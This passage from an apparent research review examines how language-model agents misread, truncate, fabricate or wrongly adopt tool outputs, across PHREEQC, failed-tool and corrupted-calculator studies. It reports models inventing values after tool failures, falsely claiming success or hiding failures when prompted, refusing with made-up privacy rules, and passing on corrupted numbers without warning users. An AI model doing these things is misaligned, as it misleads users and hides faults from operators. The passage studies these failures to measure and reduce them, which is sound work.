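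The score also depends only on how predictable the code was to the model, not on what the code returned. Xu and colleagues found that the score rises with the quality of the preceding reasoning, as rated by another model, so it gives some evidence about whether the program is right. But a model can be confident in a wrong program. If it entered 0.06 as the loan's monthly interest rate with high confidence, it would accept the resulting payment of 12,000 dollars under this rule.

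### Training a model to reason in code

In *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026) try to prevent conflicts between a model's written reasoning and its tool results. They trained THINC-4B, a model with four billion parameters, to write a short plan in words and then do all further work in code. Each block of code builds on the outputs of earlier blocks, and the answer comes from the last output. The model therefore does little reasoning in words that could lead to a different answer.

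In one analysis, 99.2% of THINC-4B's final answers were grounded in the interpreter's output, so the model could have substituted its own value in at most 0.8%. Its average accuracy on five sets of competition problems was 78.1%, compared with 73.8% for ASTER-4B, which started from the same base model but alternates between words and code. The 95% intervals extend more than four points on either side, so THINC-4B's advantage is less certain than it appears from the averages.

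99.2% of THINC-4B's answers were grounded and 78.1% were correct, so roughly a fifth of the answers must have matched the interpreter's output and still been wrong.

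## Correct results lost through misreading or rounding

A model can lose a tool's correct result without rejecting it. It may never open the part of the output that contains the value, it may read the wrong line, or it may drop a digit when it copies the number. The final answer rarely shows which error occurred. Zhang and colleagues found a way to tell these errors apart using the water-chemistry simulator PHREEQC.

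Zhang and colleagues tested agents (models that work through a series of tool calls) on 158 multiple-choice questions from *PHREEQC-MCQ-200*, each about one quantity from a simulation. They had re-run all 200 questions and dropped 42 as defective, including 17 whose values were numerically unstable. For each remaining question, an agent had to write an input file, run the PHREEQC simulator, find the quantity and choose one of four options. The wrong options usually differ from the correct value only in the last printed digit, so an estimate is not enough.

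The main comparison is between two ways of giving the agent PHREEQC's report. With inline delivery, the harness pastes up to 100,000 characters of the report into the tool output. With a table of contents, the harness leaves the report in a file and returns a list of its sections with line numbers, and the agent chooses which lines to open.

### One pH value in two files

One question asks for the pH of water after a first addition of sulfuric acid. The options are 2.750, 2.751, 2.748 and 2.745. With a table of contents, GPT-5.1 took these steps:

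1. It wrote an input file that also told PHREEQC to save the pH to a second file.
2. It ran the simulation. PHREEQC printed 2.751 in its report and 2.75065 in the second file.
3. It opened the second file and read 2.75065.
4. It answered 2.750.

In one typical case, a model wrote that the simulation "gives pH = 2.75065, which rounds to 2.750". The model had cut off the extra digits instead of rounding to 2.751. The table of contents listed the section of the report that contains 2.751, but the model never opened it. When the harness pasted the report into the tool output, GPT-5.1 answered 2.751.

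### Build, exposure and closure

Zhang and colleagues divide the path to a correct answer into three stages and measure a rate for each:

- **Build (p):** how often the agent's own simulations printed the gold value.
- **Exposure (s):** how often the agent saw the gold value, given that a simulation had printed it.
- **Closure (c):** how often the agent answered with the gold value, given that it had seen it.

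The accuracy is then

accuracy = p × s × c + u

where u is the share of questions that the agent answered correctly without having seen the gold value. These answers are guesses, or the option nearest to some other value.

Assigning the stages requires no human or LLM judge, because re-running the agent's input files shows what it computed and searching the tool outputs shows what the tools returned. The researchers also read 58 numeric traces by hand and agreed with the automatic label in 52. Most disagreements arose because the right number also appeared in the output for a different solution or reaction step.

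These are GPT-5.2's rates, in percent:

| Stage | Inline | Table of contents |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 65.0 | 62.5 |
| Exposure | 96.6 | 90.7 |
| Closure | 95.3 | 82.4 |
| Product of the three | 59.8 | 46.7 |

With a table of contents, GPT-5.2 computed, saw and reported the gold value on 46.7% of the 137 questions with numeric answers (0.625 × 0.907 × 0.824 = 0.467). Its overall accuracy of 58.0% covers all 158 questions, including some that ask for a name, a comparison or a count, so subtracting 46.7 from 58.0 does not give u.

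Replacing one table-of-contents rate at a time with its inline counterpart shows which stage matters most. Raising closure to its inline rate of 95.3% increases the product by 7.3 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for exposure and 1.9 for build. Most of GPT-5.2's loss with the table of contents therefore occurs after the right number has appeared in its context.

Build is still the lowest of the three rates under either delivery. It was also the weak point for a person with eight years of PHREEQC experience. This person attempted 75 of the questions, got 60 right and 2 wrong, and declined the other 13, mostly because the simulation matched none of the options. The agents could not decline. When GPT-5.1 found no match under inline delivery, it tended to pick the nearest option, which was correct about a third of the time. Depending on the model and delivery, 5% to 31% of the correct numeric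 answers came from agents that had never seen the gold value.

### Agents that never open the report

When they had a table of contents, the three GPT models did not open the report in 42% to 60% of runs. They usually answered from the second file, which they had designed themselves. The truncation column below covers traces where the value the agent saw rounds to the correct option but truncates to a wrong one.

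| Model | Never opened the report (%) | Chose the truncated option | Correct after seeing the report's figure (%) | Correct after seeing only a longer figure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.5 | 1 of 35 | 99.7 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.8 | 15 of 31 | 99.4 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3 | 26 of 35 | 100.0 | 72.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.0 | 19 of 27 | 100.0 | 66.3 |

In all 60 cases where a GPT model truncated a number, the number came from the agent's own file. These files also account for most of the exposure losses. For example, an agent might save the logarithm of a quantity and never see the value the question asked for.

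Zhang and colleagues read the traces of 30 losses by hand, and only one involved opening the wrong section. The traces therefore don't support the explanation that *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* gave in July 2026, that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 scored lower because they had difficulty navigating the report.

A model can read a self-made file and still answer correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read one in 63% of runs, about as often as GPT-5.4, but it usually opened the report too and almost always rounded correctly. In traces where the model had seen both the report's figure and a longer one that truncates to a wrong option, Sonnet answered correctly in 32 of 33, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 together did so in 3 of 12. These samples are small, but they suggest that seeing the right figure does not reliably prevent errors in the two GPT models.

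### The same simulation with two kinds of delivery

Across all runs, the table of contents lowered accuracy by 11.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 7.9 points for GPT-5.2. The drop for GPT-5.2 is not statistically significant after correction for testing five models. The runs also differed in other ways, since each agent wrote its own simulations and the prompts described the tool differently.

Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled test. They took GPT-5.2's inline runs and stopped each one at its first successful simulation, which gave 131 starting points. The model continued from each point three times with the report inline and three times with a table of contents. The history, files and prompt were the same, and the model could not run PHREEQC again.

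Inline delivery gave 280 correct answers out of 393 (71.2%) and the table of contents gave 243 (61.8%), a difference of 9.4 percentage points (95% interval 4.6 to 14.5). Report length does not explain the difference, because the table of contents still scored 10.1 points lower on the 115 reports short enough to paste in full.

An accuracy score can hide this problem completely. GPT-5.4's accuracy hardly changed with the table of contents, but its build rate rose from 73.7% to 80.0% and its closure rate fell from 99.0% to 89.0%.

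### Naming the file or explaining how to round

Zhang and colleagues tested two instructions. In the first, they told the agent to round to the nearest value and not to truncate, which should help if the agents were simply bad at rounding. In the second, they called the report authoritative, told the agent to copy the value exactly as printed there, and warned it against answering from its own files. This should help if the problem is which file the agents read.

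| Model and instruction | Never opened the report (%) | Chose the truncated option | Closure (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, none | 57.0 | 11 of 15 | 83.5 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.2, how to round | 55.1 | 17 of 25 | 81.5 | 59.5 |
| GPT-5.2, which file to use | 0.0 | no cases | 98.8 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5.1, none | 48.7 | 3 of 5 | 89.3 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.1, how to round | 45.9 | 14 of 19 | 81.8 | 56.6 |
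| GPT-5.1, which file to use | 1.6 | no cases | 99.2 | 61.7 |

Naming the file restored closure to about 99% and raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 73.4% to 81.6%. The rounding instruction did not reduce truncation or improve closure.

The comparison is imperfect because the instruction about the file also explained that unrounded values can match a neighboring option, and because the researchers tried only one wording of each instruction. But they got a similar result without any instruction by pasting in every report of up to 100,000 characters and using the table of contents only for longer ones. Closure then rose to 94.9% for GPT-5.2 and 98.5% for GPT-5.1.

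*Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o and other models of the time were poor at rounding long numbers to a fixed number of significant digits without tools. In the PHREEQC traces, the GPT models chose the truncated option in 72% of cases where its digits were the first digits of the printed number, as 2.750 is of 2.75065. The share was 39% when the option and the printed number were in different notations. This suggests that the models were partly matching digits instead of rounding, although the two groups contain different questions. The GPT models ran without a reasoning setting and Claude without extended thinking, so models that reason at length before answering may behave differently.

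### Is a truncated digit unfaithful?

The answer 2.750 differs from the tool's 2.75065 by 0.00065. It passes at a tolerance of 1% but fails a rule that allows an error of half a unit in the last stated digit. The difference changes the hydrogen-ion activity by only about 0.15%, so it would not mislead a user who wanted to know how acidic the water is.

The sentence "2.75065 rounds to 2.750" is still false, and a figure with three decimal places implies that all three are right. It seems fair to call the answer unfaithful at its stated precision but to report such errors separately from invented values. A user could safely ignore most of these errors, but not an answer like 1,250 dollars for the loan.

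Strict scoring does not separate answers that are slightly off from dangerous errors. *WirelessBench* (2026), a test on wireless networks, compared its usual tolerances with a near-exact limit of 0.1%. GPT-4o's score fell from 68.0% to 51.8% under the strict limit, mostly because many answers were close but not exact. The score of a system that verified its answers with tools fell less, from 84.6% to 79.1%. An answer in the wrong unit fails under both rules, so the tolerant score is the better measure of dangerous errors.

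Rounding can also cause errors before the final answer. In an example from *CocoaBench* (2026), an agent had to calculate a volume-weighted average of a year of gasoline prices. It rounded the intermediate sums and answered 4.217, but the expected value was 4.216. This would be a build failure in the PHREEQC scheme because the agent never computed the right value. An answer of 4.217 is still faithful, since it matches what the agent computed.

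A test's own rounding can also make correct calculations look wrong. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), which tests small models on tool use in Polish, found that rounding had affected 14 of 96 apparent arithmetic failures in its first full run. Some models had calculated correctly but rounded at a different step from the one used for the gold value. The fix was to choose temperatures whose average and Fahrenheit conversion are exact, so that intermediate rounding doesn't change the answer.

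### How much the answer options inflate the loss

In the PHREEQC questions, an answer with one wrong digit often exactly matches a wrong option. Zhang and colleagues estimated the effect by counting every truncated answer as correct. For GPT-5.2, this reduced the loss from the table of contents from 8.4 to 2.8 points, so about two thirds of the loss depended on the options being very close together. For GPT-5.1, the loss fell only from 10.8 to 8.5 points. Most of GPT-5.1's remaining loss came from values it had not seen and from fewer lucky answers.

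The options might also have made the agents prefer the longer number, since more digits seem useful for telling 2.750 from 2.751. To check this, the researchers removed the options and asked GPT-5.4 for the value. With a table of contents, the model still did not open the report on 97 of 145 questions. It read a file of its own each time, and 87 of the 97 answers had more digits than the gold value.

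The choice of file therefore does not depend on the options, but most of the truncation penalty does. For most of these questions, the grader accepted any value within just under half a unit of the gold value's last digit, so an answer of 2.75065 would pass. GPT-5.4 answered correctly on 55 of the 97 questions where it skipped the report (57%) and on 31 of the other 48 (65%). This check cannot show whether the table of contents lowered accuracy, because there was no logged inline run to compare against.

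### Long outputs in other harnesses

A harness can truncate a very long output or save it to a file. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) notes that truncation is simple but loses whatever is cut, while a file keeps the full output but the model must then fetch the parts it needs.

File delivery has also lowered accuracy outside chemistry. Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, gave agents 116 questions about long conversation histories, using ten combinations of model and harness. When the agents searched for exact text, delivering the results as files lowered accuracy in nine combinations and left it unchanged in one. The accuracy of GPT-5.4 in the Codex CLI harness fell from 93.1% to 55.2%. When the agents searched by meaning instead, files raised accuracy in five combinations and lowered it in five. Sen and colleagues measured only final accuracy, so it is unclear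 whether the agents skipped the files or misread them.

When a harness cuts a tool's output, the model never sees the missing part and cannot prevent the loss. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) studied an agent that diagnoses faults from Linux system records. The harness had cut about a third of 11,189 tool outputs at a fixed length, although the largest prompt filled less than 6% of the model's context window. In the cut outputs, a list near the start survived 99.3% of the time, while one near the end survived only 4.7%.

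The loss did not always produce wrong answers. In a controlled test, the agent identified the faulty process in 14 of 15 runs with complete outputs and 15 of 15 with cut ones. It could find the process by other routes, but the median number of tool calls rose from 53 with complete outputs to 68 with cut ones. On a larger record without a second route, the agent succeeded in 3 of 6 runs with complete outputs and none of 5 with cut ones.

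Truncated tool outputs can be rare and still affect most runs. *TurnCost* (2026) found signs of truncation in only 0.92% of 56,164 tool outputs from coding agents, but these came from 367 of 600 runs. Agents may also not ask for the missing part. In *Agents Don't Paginate*, Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026) found no request for a second part in their logs of over-long outputs, though they do not claim this of the logs from two outside teams.

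Models can misread a tool's output even when they receive all of it. Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, tested 15 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, on questions about long structured outputs such as hotel listings. As the output grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 7% for GPT-4o and by 91% for Mistral-large. On 37 questions with long PHREEQC reports, *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* raised the limit on report text pasted into the prompt from 100,000 to 500,000 characters, and accuracy fell for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 but rose for GPT-5.1.

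Agents also mistake one quantity in the output for another, which a plain number check would miss. In one PHREEQC trace, an agent named talc as the mineral that had dissolved the most because it read the amount of talc left at the end, 23.333 moles, as the amount that had reacted. In another, Claude Opus 4.6 confused total alkalinity with bicarbonate concentration.

One remedy is to have the model write code that extracts the value from the tool's output. Kate and colleagues found that this was more accurate for every model when the question required filtering or combining entries, but 10 of the 15 models looked up single values more accurately by reading the output directly. The PHREEQC agents used a version of the code remedy when they asked the simulator to save only the pH, and the file contained the right value. GPT-5.1 made its error when it shortened 2.75065 itself, which code could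 have done instead.

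## What models report when the tool fails or returns a wrong value

In most of the errors described so far, the tool itself worked. A tool can also go wrong, in three ways that call for different answers:

- It signals a failure, for example with the status "error" after a timeout.
- It reports success but returns nothing usable, such as an empty field or the text "[REDACTED]".
- It reports success and returns a plausible wrong number, such as 1,438.92 dollars for the loan payment instead of 1,199.10.

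If the tool returns no usable number, the model should report that. A plausible wrong number is harder to handle because the model must first detect the error, and a model that rejects tool outputs too readily will also reject correct ones.

### Four labels for an answer after a failure

Sethi and colleagues tested a model's output when its tool returns no usable value. Their 1,024 items cover 16 invented internal systems, including ones for bank accounts, stock levels and medical results. Each item is a question about an exact value, such as the balance of account ACCT-88213-K. The accounts are fictional, so the balance cannot be in the model's training data. The harness forces a tool call and returns the same failed output however often the model repeats the call.

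An LLM judge, Gemini-2.5-pro, gives each answer one of four labels. The table shows how the labels apply when the account tool returns the status "ok" and the value "#Zx!!".

| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| Honest report | The answer says that the service returned an unreadable value and gives no balance. |
| Unfaithful refusal | "I am not able to access account balances." |
| Hedged | "The balance appears to be #Zx!!, though this may be corrupted." |
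| Fabrication | "The current balance is $4,182.30", or the same sentence with "#Zx!!" |

The refusal is unfaithful because the tool's description says that it provides account balances. With N answers, of which N_F are fabrications and N_U are unfaithful refusals, the two rates are

fabrication rate = N_F / N

dishonest rate = (N_F + N_U) / N

The main results are for Gemini-2.5-flash, a 2025 model, on the 688 items that ask for something within the tool's stated purpose. The fabrication rate was 13.95%, and the dishonest rate, which also counts unfaithful refusals, was 14.10% (95% interval 8.05% to 20.75%). These published percentages correspond to 96 fabrications and one unfaithful refusal.

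### The effect of an error message

The model's honesty depended mostly on whether the tool signalled the failure. The table gives the dishonest rate under two prompts, with 86 items for each type of failure. The deployment prompt, which produced the 14.10%, instructs the model to base its answer on the value the tool returns. The neutral prompt omits that instruction.

| Failure | Status | Neutral prompt (%) | Deployment prompt (%) |
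|---|---|---|---|
| Server error | Error | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Timeout | Error | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Redacted value | OK | 30.2 | 45.3 |
| Corrupted value | OK | 16.3 | 23.3 |
| Outdated or expired value | OK | 7.0 | 18.6 |
| Required field missing | OK | 11.6 | 14.0 |
| Empty result | OK | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| Output cut off before the value | OK | 8.1 | 3.5 |

Under the deployment prompt, the model was honest in all 172 cases where the tool returned an error status, although a true dishonesty rate of around 2% could produce that result by chance. When the tool returned a success status, 18.8% of the 516 answers were dishonest. The overall dishonesty rate of 14.10% weights the eight failures equally, but a real system would have a different mix of failures.

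The 45.3% fabrication rate for redacted values includes answers that repeat the placeholder as well as answers that invent a balance. The published rates do not separate the two, although "The balance is [REDACTED]" would mislead few users and an invented "$4,182.30" could do real harm.

An error message is less effective when the user pushes for a result. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed, and had people score 3,600 responses. With an ordinary prompt, 22.8% of the responses falsely claimed success. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 34.0% of its responses and GPT-5.6 Terra in 25.0%.

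Most of the false claims came from tasks whose prompts forced a choice or asked the model to conceal the failure. For these two models and Nemotron Super 3, the rate was 85.0% on forced-choice tasks and also high on concealment tasks. It was near zero when the prompt was neutral, expressed urgency or mentioned an expected answer. Forced-choice tasks made up a fifth of the set, so they contributed 17 points to the three models' average of 28.5%. The tasks in each group also differed in content, so the wording may not be the only cause. Even so, the 0.0% rate that Sethi and colleagues reported probably holds only for plain requests.

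### Requiring a retrieval status

Sethi and colleagues examined the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks and found that none includes instructions for what to do when a tool fails. They ran three of these prompts on Gemini-2.5-flash. The dishonest rate was 24.67% with the CrewAI prompt, 13.41% with the LlamaIndex prompt and 12.06% with the smolagents prompt. The CrewAI and LlamaIndex figures come from a simpler, single-turn procedure, so the ranking is uncertain.

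The most effective remedy was to require the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" on a line before its answer. Adding this requirement to the deployment prompt cut the dishonest rate from 14.10% to 0.87%, or 6 of 688 answers. Adding an instruction to verify the output instead reduced the rate only to 6.54%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the status line works because it gives the model a permitted alternative to answering. But the instruction requiring the line also lists most of the failures in the test, including redacted placeholders and unreadable text, so the list may account for part of the improvement.

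Zhu and colleagues got a similar result by requiring four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action. False claims of success fell from 22.8% to 0.8%, compared with 9.3% for a plain instruction not to make unsupported claims.

Neither test includes a working tool. A model that always wrote "FAILED" would have a dishonest rate of zero, so these results do not show whether the required lines also make models reject valid outputs.

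The status line had less effect with the other prompts, where the rate fell from 13.41% to 3.56% for LlamaIndex and from 12.06% to 5.81% for smolagents. A monitoring program can still use the line, because almost all answers marked "FAILED" were honest reports and nearly half of the answers without the line were fabrications.

### Other models and the limits of the judge

Sethi and colleagues also tested three other models, but they report only the change in each model's fabrication rate. Moving from the neutral to the deployment prompt raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, 15.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 6.2 for gpt-oss-120b, compared with 5.5 for Gemini-2.5-flash. Telling a model to rely on its tool therefore seems to encourage fabrication when the tool returns nothing useful. But the same instruction reduced unfaithful refusals in Gemini-2.5-flash from 12 to 1.

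The judge is a weak point. It belongs to the same model family as Gemini-2.5-flash, and a single annotator checked only 30 of its labels. The annotator agreed with the judge on 17 of 18 answers (94.4%) from the main analysis, but confirmed none of its ten unfaithful-refusal labels on items outside the tool's purpose. A second judge never used the unfaithful-refusal label. The first judge used the hedged label once in 5,111 answers, so there is almost no evidence about hedging.

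The measured rate of fabrication depends on how a study defines fabrication as much as on the judge. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) found fabrication in 56.6% of 396 answers that GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama models gave after a tool reported success but returned empty, incomplete or unreadable data. Singh counts "there is no profile data available" for a user as a fabrication, but counts an answer that the model was "unable to retrieve the profile" as honest. In many databases an empty list means that no record exists, so the first answer may be a fair reading of the output. The 56.6% is therefore not comparable with the rates from Sethi and colleagues.

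Singh found only one unfaithful refusal under a neutral prompt. When the models were instructed to prioritise privacy and data security, they gave 15 in 380 answers, 9 of them about medical records. One answer said a patient's allergy history was off limits "due to privacy and security protocols", although no such rule existed and the tool had failed. Such an answer also hides the fault from the people who run the system, because it looks like a policy working as intended.

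### The broken calculator of 2024

When a tool reports success but returns a wrong number, its output has no placeholder or missing field to indicate the error. Sun and colleagues tested this case in 2024 with 300 equations such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with three integers and two operations. They corrupted a calculator's result by replacing a digit, changing the magnitude or reversing the sign, and put it in the prompt. A correct result of 25, for example, could become 21, 205 or −25.

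The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The warning said that the tool "can sometimes give incorrect answers" and asked the model to verify the output.

| Model | Best unaided score | Correct calculator | Broken, no warning | Broken, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5 | 90.3 | 98.3 | 83.7 | 90 |
| GPT-4 | 89.7 | 97.7 | 76.0 | 82 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3 | 98.7 | 22.7 | 53 |
| Command-R+ | 77.3 | 93.7 | 56.7 | 76 |
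| Command-R | 63.3 | 86.3 | 16.0 | 14 |

Sun and colleagues report in their main text that when the tool returned a wrong value, accuracy fell up to 47 points below the best unaided score. That figure matches their result for Command-R, but their appendix shows a fall of 62.6 points for GPT-3.5. The models often copied the wrong result and invented a justification for it. A warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 30 points but did not help Command-R.

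In another test, Sun and colleagues asked the models only to accept or reject each of the 300 corrupted results and 300 correct ones. After a warning, GPT-3.5 and Command-R rejected many correct results too. Across the models, rejection depended more on how many characters had changed than on the size of the numerical error. Models also rejected far fewer wrong results when the correct answer was above a million, where results are hardest to check without a tool.

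### Newer models with corrupted tools

Yang and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 with 14 models and a Python interpreter. Their 300 problems included logarithms and powers as well as simpler arithmetic. The harness ran the model's code, then multiplied or divided every number in the output by a fixed factor between 1.01 and 2. For half of the problems, it also reversed the sign. With a factor of 1.2 and no change of sign, the loan payment would become $1,438.92 or $999.25.

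The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the model gave a corrupted number as its answer. The override rate is the adoption rate on problems that the model got right without a tool in at least two of three attempts.

| Model | Unaided accuracy (%) | Adoption rate (%) | Override rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-flash | 94.0 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 91.1 | 19.2 | 17.0 |
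| Gemma-4-31B | 83.4 | 20.4 | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85.3 | 48.4 | 42.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 93.1 | 48.8 | 49.1 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 93.6 | 60.4 | 60.2 |
| Average of all 14 models | 85.3 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

A model that can solve a problem unaided can still adopt a wrong number from a tool. GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.7-flash are almost equally accurate unaided, but GPT-5.4-nano adopted corrupted numbers about seven times as often. Models adopted larger errors only somewhat less often. When the tool's number was off by a factor of about 2 to 101, the average adoption rate was still 24.5%.

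It is hard to say whether models have improved since 2024, because how often they adopt a wrong number depends heavily on how it reaches them. In one comparison, six models adopted the wrong number 40.2% of the time when it came from a tool call, but only 1.8% of the time when the user supplied the same output in the prompt. Sun and colleagues also put the calculator's result in the prompt, so their experiment may have understated how often models adopt wrong results from tools they call themselves.

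Yang and colleagues did not test the strongest models of the time with the interpreter, but they tested four of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, with a corrupted web search on 90 questions. Each model adopted the planted answer about half the time, though a search result is harder to check than a calculation.

### Reminders and mandatory checks

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured whether models notice a fault during a multi-step task. Six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, worked through 24 such tasks, and the harness inserted one fault per run. The models treated the tool's output as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message and in 58.8% of runs with a plausible wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of runs when the tool had worked, so the 58.8% overstates their ability to detect errors.

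The versions trained to reason noticed faults 9.3 points less often than the ordinary versions from the same families. But a fault counted as noticed only if the model's written output showed it, so a model that silently corrected a value was scored as having missed it. Kraishan also instructed the two Claude models to check after each call whether the result was as expected, but this hardly changed how often they noticed faults.

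*When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 31 mathematics problems, corrupting at most one tool result in each run. Accuracy fell from 100% to 72.4% for Haiku and 81.5% for Sonnet. When the harness sent the first answer back and required the model to reconsider it, both models correctly answered every problem with a corrupted tool result. When the model could instead choose whether to call a verifier, accuracy stayed between 79% and 85%, mainly because the models seldom called it.

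This recovery was easier than it would be with a permanently broken tool, because the fault affected only one call and repeating the call returned the right value. The model did this in 11 of the 55 runs with a mandatory check. The problems were also easy enough to solve without a tool. In the interpreter experiment, the same factor applied to every call, and an instruction to verify conflicting results lowered the adoption rate only from 40.2% to 30.4%.

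Models rarely tell the user about a conflict. Yang and colleagues found a warning in 4.2% of the answers that adopted a corrupted search result or calculation. Giving such an answer without a warning is dishonest as well as incorrect if the model noticed the problem, and the written reasoning of some models shows that they did.

### Tests that reward opposite behaviour

A model that always accepts tool results would never ignore one in ToolFailBench, where Soni treats the returned value as correct even if it looks wrong, but it would adopt every corrupted number in the interpreter experiment. A model that always uses its own answer would do badly in ToolFailBench but well on any corrupted problem it can solve unaided. Each test is reasonable on its own, but training a model on only one would teach it to always accept or always override tool results instead of judging when they are wrong.

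The tests conflict partly because they measure different things. A model that repeats the calculator's wrong result, 1,438.92, is faithful to the tool but incorrect. If it instead gives the right figure, 1,199.10, and credits the calculator, its answer is correct but unfaithful, as Claude Opus 4.6's was when it credited a tool with an answer the model had worked out itself. A model can avoid both faults by giving both numbers and saying where each came from.

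That still leaves the question of which number the user should rely on. Suppose the tool is wrong with probability f and the model's own answer is wrong with probability e. If these errors are independent and exactly one of the two numbers is right, the odds that the tool is the one at fault are

odds = f × (1 − e) / (e × (1 − f))

The odds exceed 1 only if f is greater than e, so a model should prefer its own number only when it is less likely than the tool to be wrong. The average model in the interpreter experiment got 14.7% of the problems wrong unaided. If an ordinary interpreter returned one wrong result in a thousand, the odds would be about 1 to 170, and the model should nearly always accept the output. Neither the corrupted runs nor ToolFailBench can show whether a model weighs the tool's reliability against its own, because f was fixed at 1 by design in the former and is 0 in the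 latter.

### Evidence that justifies doubt

A model's average error rate is only a starting point, because its chance of error on a particular problem, e, can be very small. When a tool returned 88/5 for 2x² − 2 at x = 3, Claude Sonnet 5 calculated 2 × 9 − 2 = 16, repeated the call and received 16. Rejecting 88/5 was reasonable because the model was very unlikely to get such a simple calculation wrong.

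A model can reject some wrong tool outputs without knowing the correct answer. The first month's interest on the loan is 200,000 × 0.005 = 1,000 dollars, so a monthly payment of 999.25 dollars would never repay it. The payment also cannot exceed 1,000 + 200,000/360 = 1,555.56 dollars, which is the first month's interest plus 1/360 of the principal, because the interest falls as the borrower repays.

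The wrong value of 1,438.92 lies between these limits, so detecting the error requires a separate calculation. At that payment, the borrower would clear the loan after about 238 months instead of 360. A check by a different method is better evidence than a feeling that the number looks high, or than a second attempt by the same method, which may repeat the mistake.

The model cannot make such a calculation for a bank balance or today's share price. Its estimate is likely to be wrong, so the model should accept a surprising value from the tool unless the trace contains a reason to question it, such as an old date, the wrong currency or a conflicting source. The confidence rule from Xu and colleagues does not help here either, because it depends only on the model's code.

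When a tool's result is in doubt, a model can also run another check before changing its answer. Another call usually uses few resources, so it can be worth making even when the tool is probably right. In the interpreter experiment, repeating the calculation would have returned the same wrong value, but a model could have exposed the fault by printing the number 1 and getting 1.2 back.

Information about a tool's reliability has little effect on how often models adopt its wrong results. Yang and colleagues gave corrupted search results a reliability label, and six models adopted them 70.3% of the time when the label was "Low" and 74.9% when it was "High".

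Sometimes the trace contains no evidence of a problem. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes an archive search that returned at most 20 records and began its output with "Found 20 document(s)", although 4,772 matched. A model that reported 20 matches would be repeating the output, and a checker that compared the two would pass the answer. Changing the tool's wording is the better remedy in such cases. In an experiment with 1,200 runs, adding the missing information to the output lowered agents' rates of unsupported claims about search coverage, result counts and estimated values by 62 to 92 percentage points.

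### A score that credits justified doubt

A fair test would present each question twice, once with a correct tool output and once with a wrong one. If h is the share of wrong outputs that the model rejects and a is the share of correct outputs that it rejects, a simple measure of judgement is

discrimination = h − a

Discrimination is 0 both for a model that accepts every tool output (0 − 0) and for one that expresses doubt about every output (1 − 1). Kraishan's figures give 0.913 − 0.268 = 0.645 for error messages and 0.588 − 0.268 = 0.32 for plausible wrong values.

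Sun and colleagues asked models to accept or reject equal numbers of correct and corrupted results, so discrimination is twice the accuracy minus 1. Without a warning or written reasoning, GPT-4 was 92% accurate, for a discrimination score of 0.84, and Command-R was 62% accurate, for a score of 0.24. These scores are not comparable with Kraishan's, because Sun and colleagues asked directly for a verdict.

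Discrimination gives missed errors and false alarms equal weight, but correct outputs are far more common in ordinary use. Suppose 10 of 1,000 tool outputs are wrong. At Kraishan's rates, a model would question about 6 of the 10 wrong outputs and about 265 of the 990 correct ones, so only about 2% of its doubts would be justified. A developer should therefore weight the two error rates by how often the tool fails and how much harm each kind of error does. For a drug dose, catching one wrong output may justify many false alarms.

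The score also has to distinguish between harmlessly questioning an output and replacing it with a wrong value. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi report that with the mandatory check, each of the two models wrongly questioned a correct output in 1 of 31 runs, but neither lost accuracy as a result. One way to divide the credit is as follows.

| Answer | Tool output correct | Tool output wrong |
|---|---|---|
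| Gives the tool's value without comment | Full | None |
| Gives the tool's value and a specific reason for doubt | Most | Some |
| Gives the model's own value, the tool's value and a reason | Little | Full if the model's value is correct |
| Gives the model's own value as if the tool had returned it | None | For correctness only |

The reason a model gives should count only if a program can confirm it. Otherwise, a model could earn credit by adding a vague warning to every answer. An LLM judge is a poor substitute for such a program. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested five judges on identifying agents that had falsely claimed success in simulated customer-service tasks. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, partly because the judges relied on confident closing language.

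A reason based on arithmetic is much easier to check. If the calculator returns 999.25 and the model rejects it because the first month's interest is 1,000 dollars, a program can check the tool output against the trace and the interest against the loan terms.

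## Counting errors in long answers with many figures

The answer to the loan question is one number, but the answer to a real financial question may contain dozens. Researchers can measure errors in such answers with the claim-level rate, which is the share of all claims that are wrong, or the response-level rate, which is the share of answers that contain at least one wrong claim. The claim-level rate can be below 1% when the response-level rate is above 40%.

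### Splitting an answer into claims

Suppose a model answers the loan question with "The monthly payment is 1,199.10 dollars, so you will repay 431,676 dollars in total, of which 231,676 dollars is interest." This sentence contains three claims, because someone could check each amount separately.

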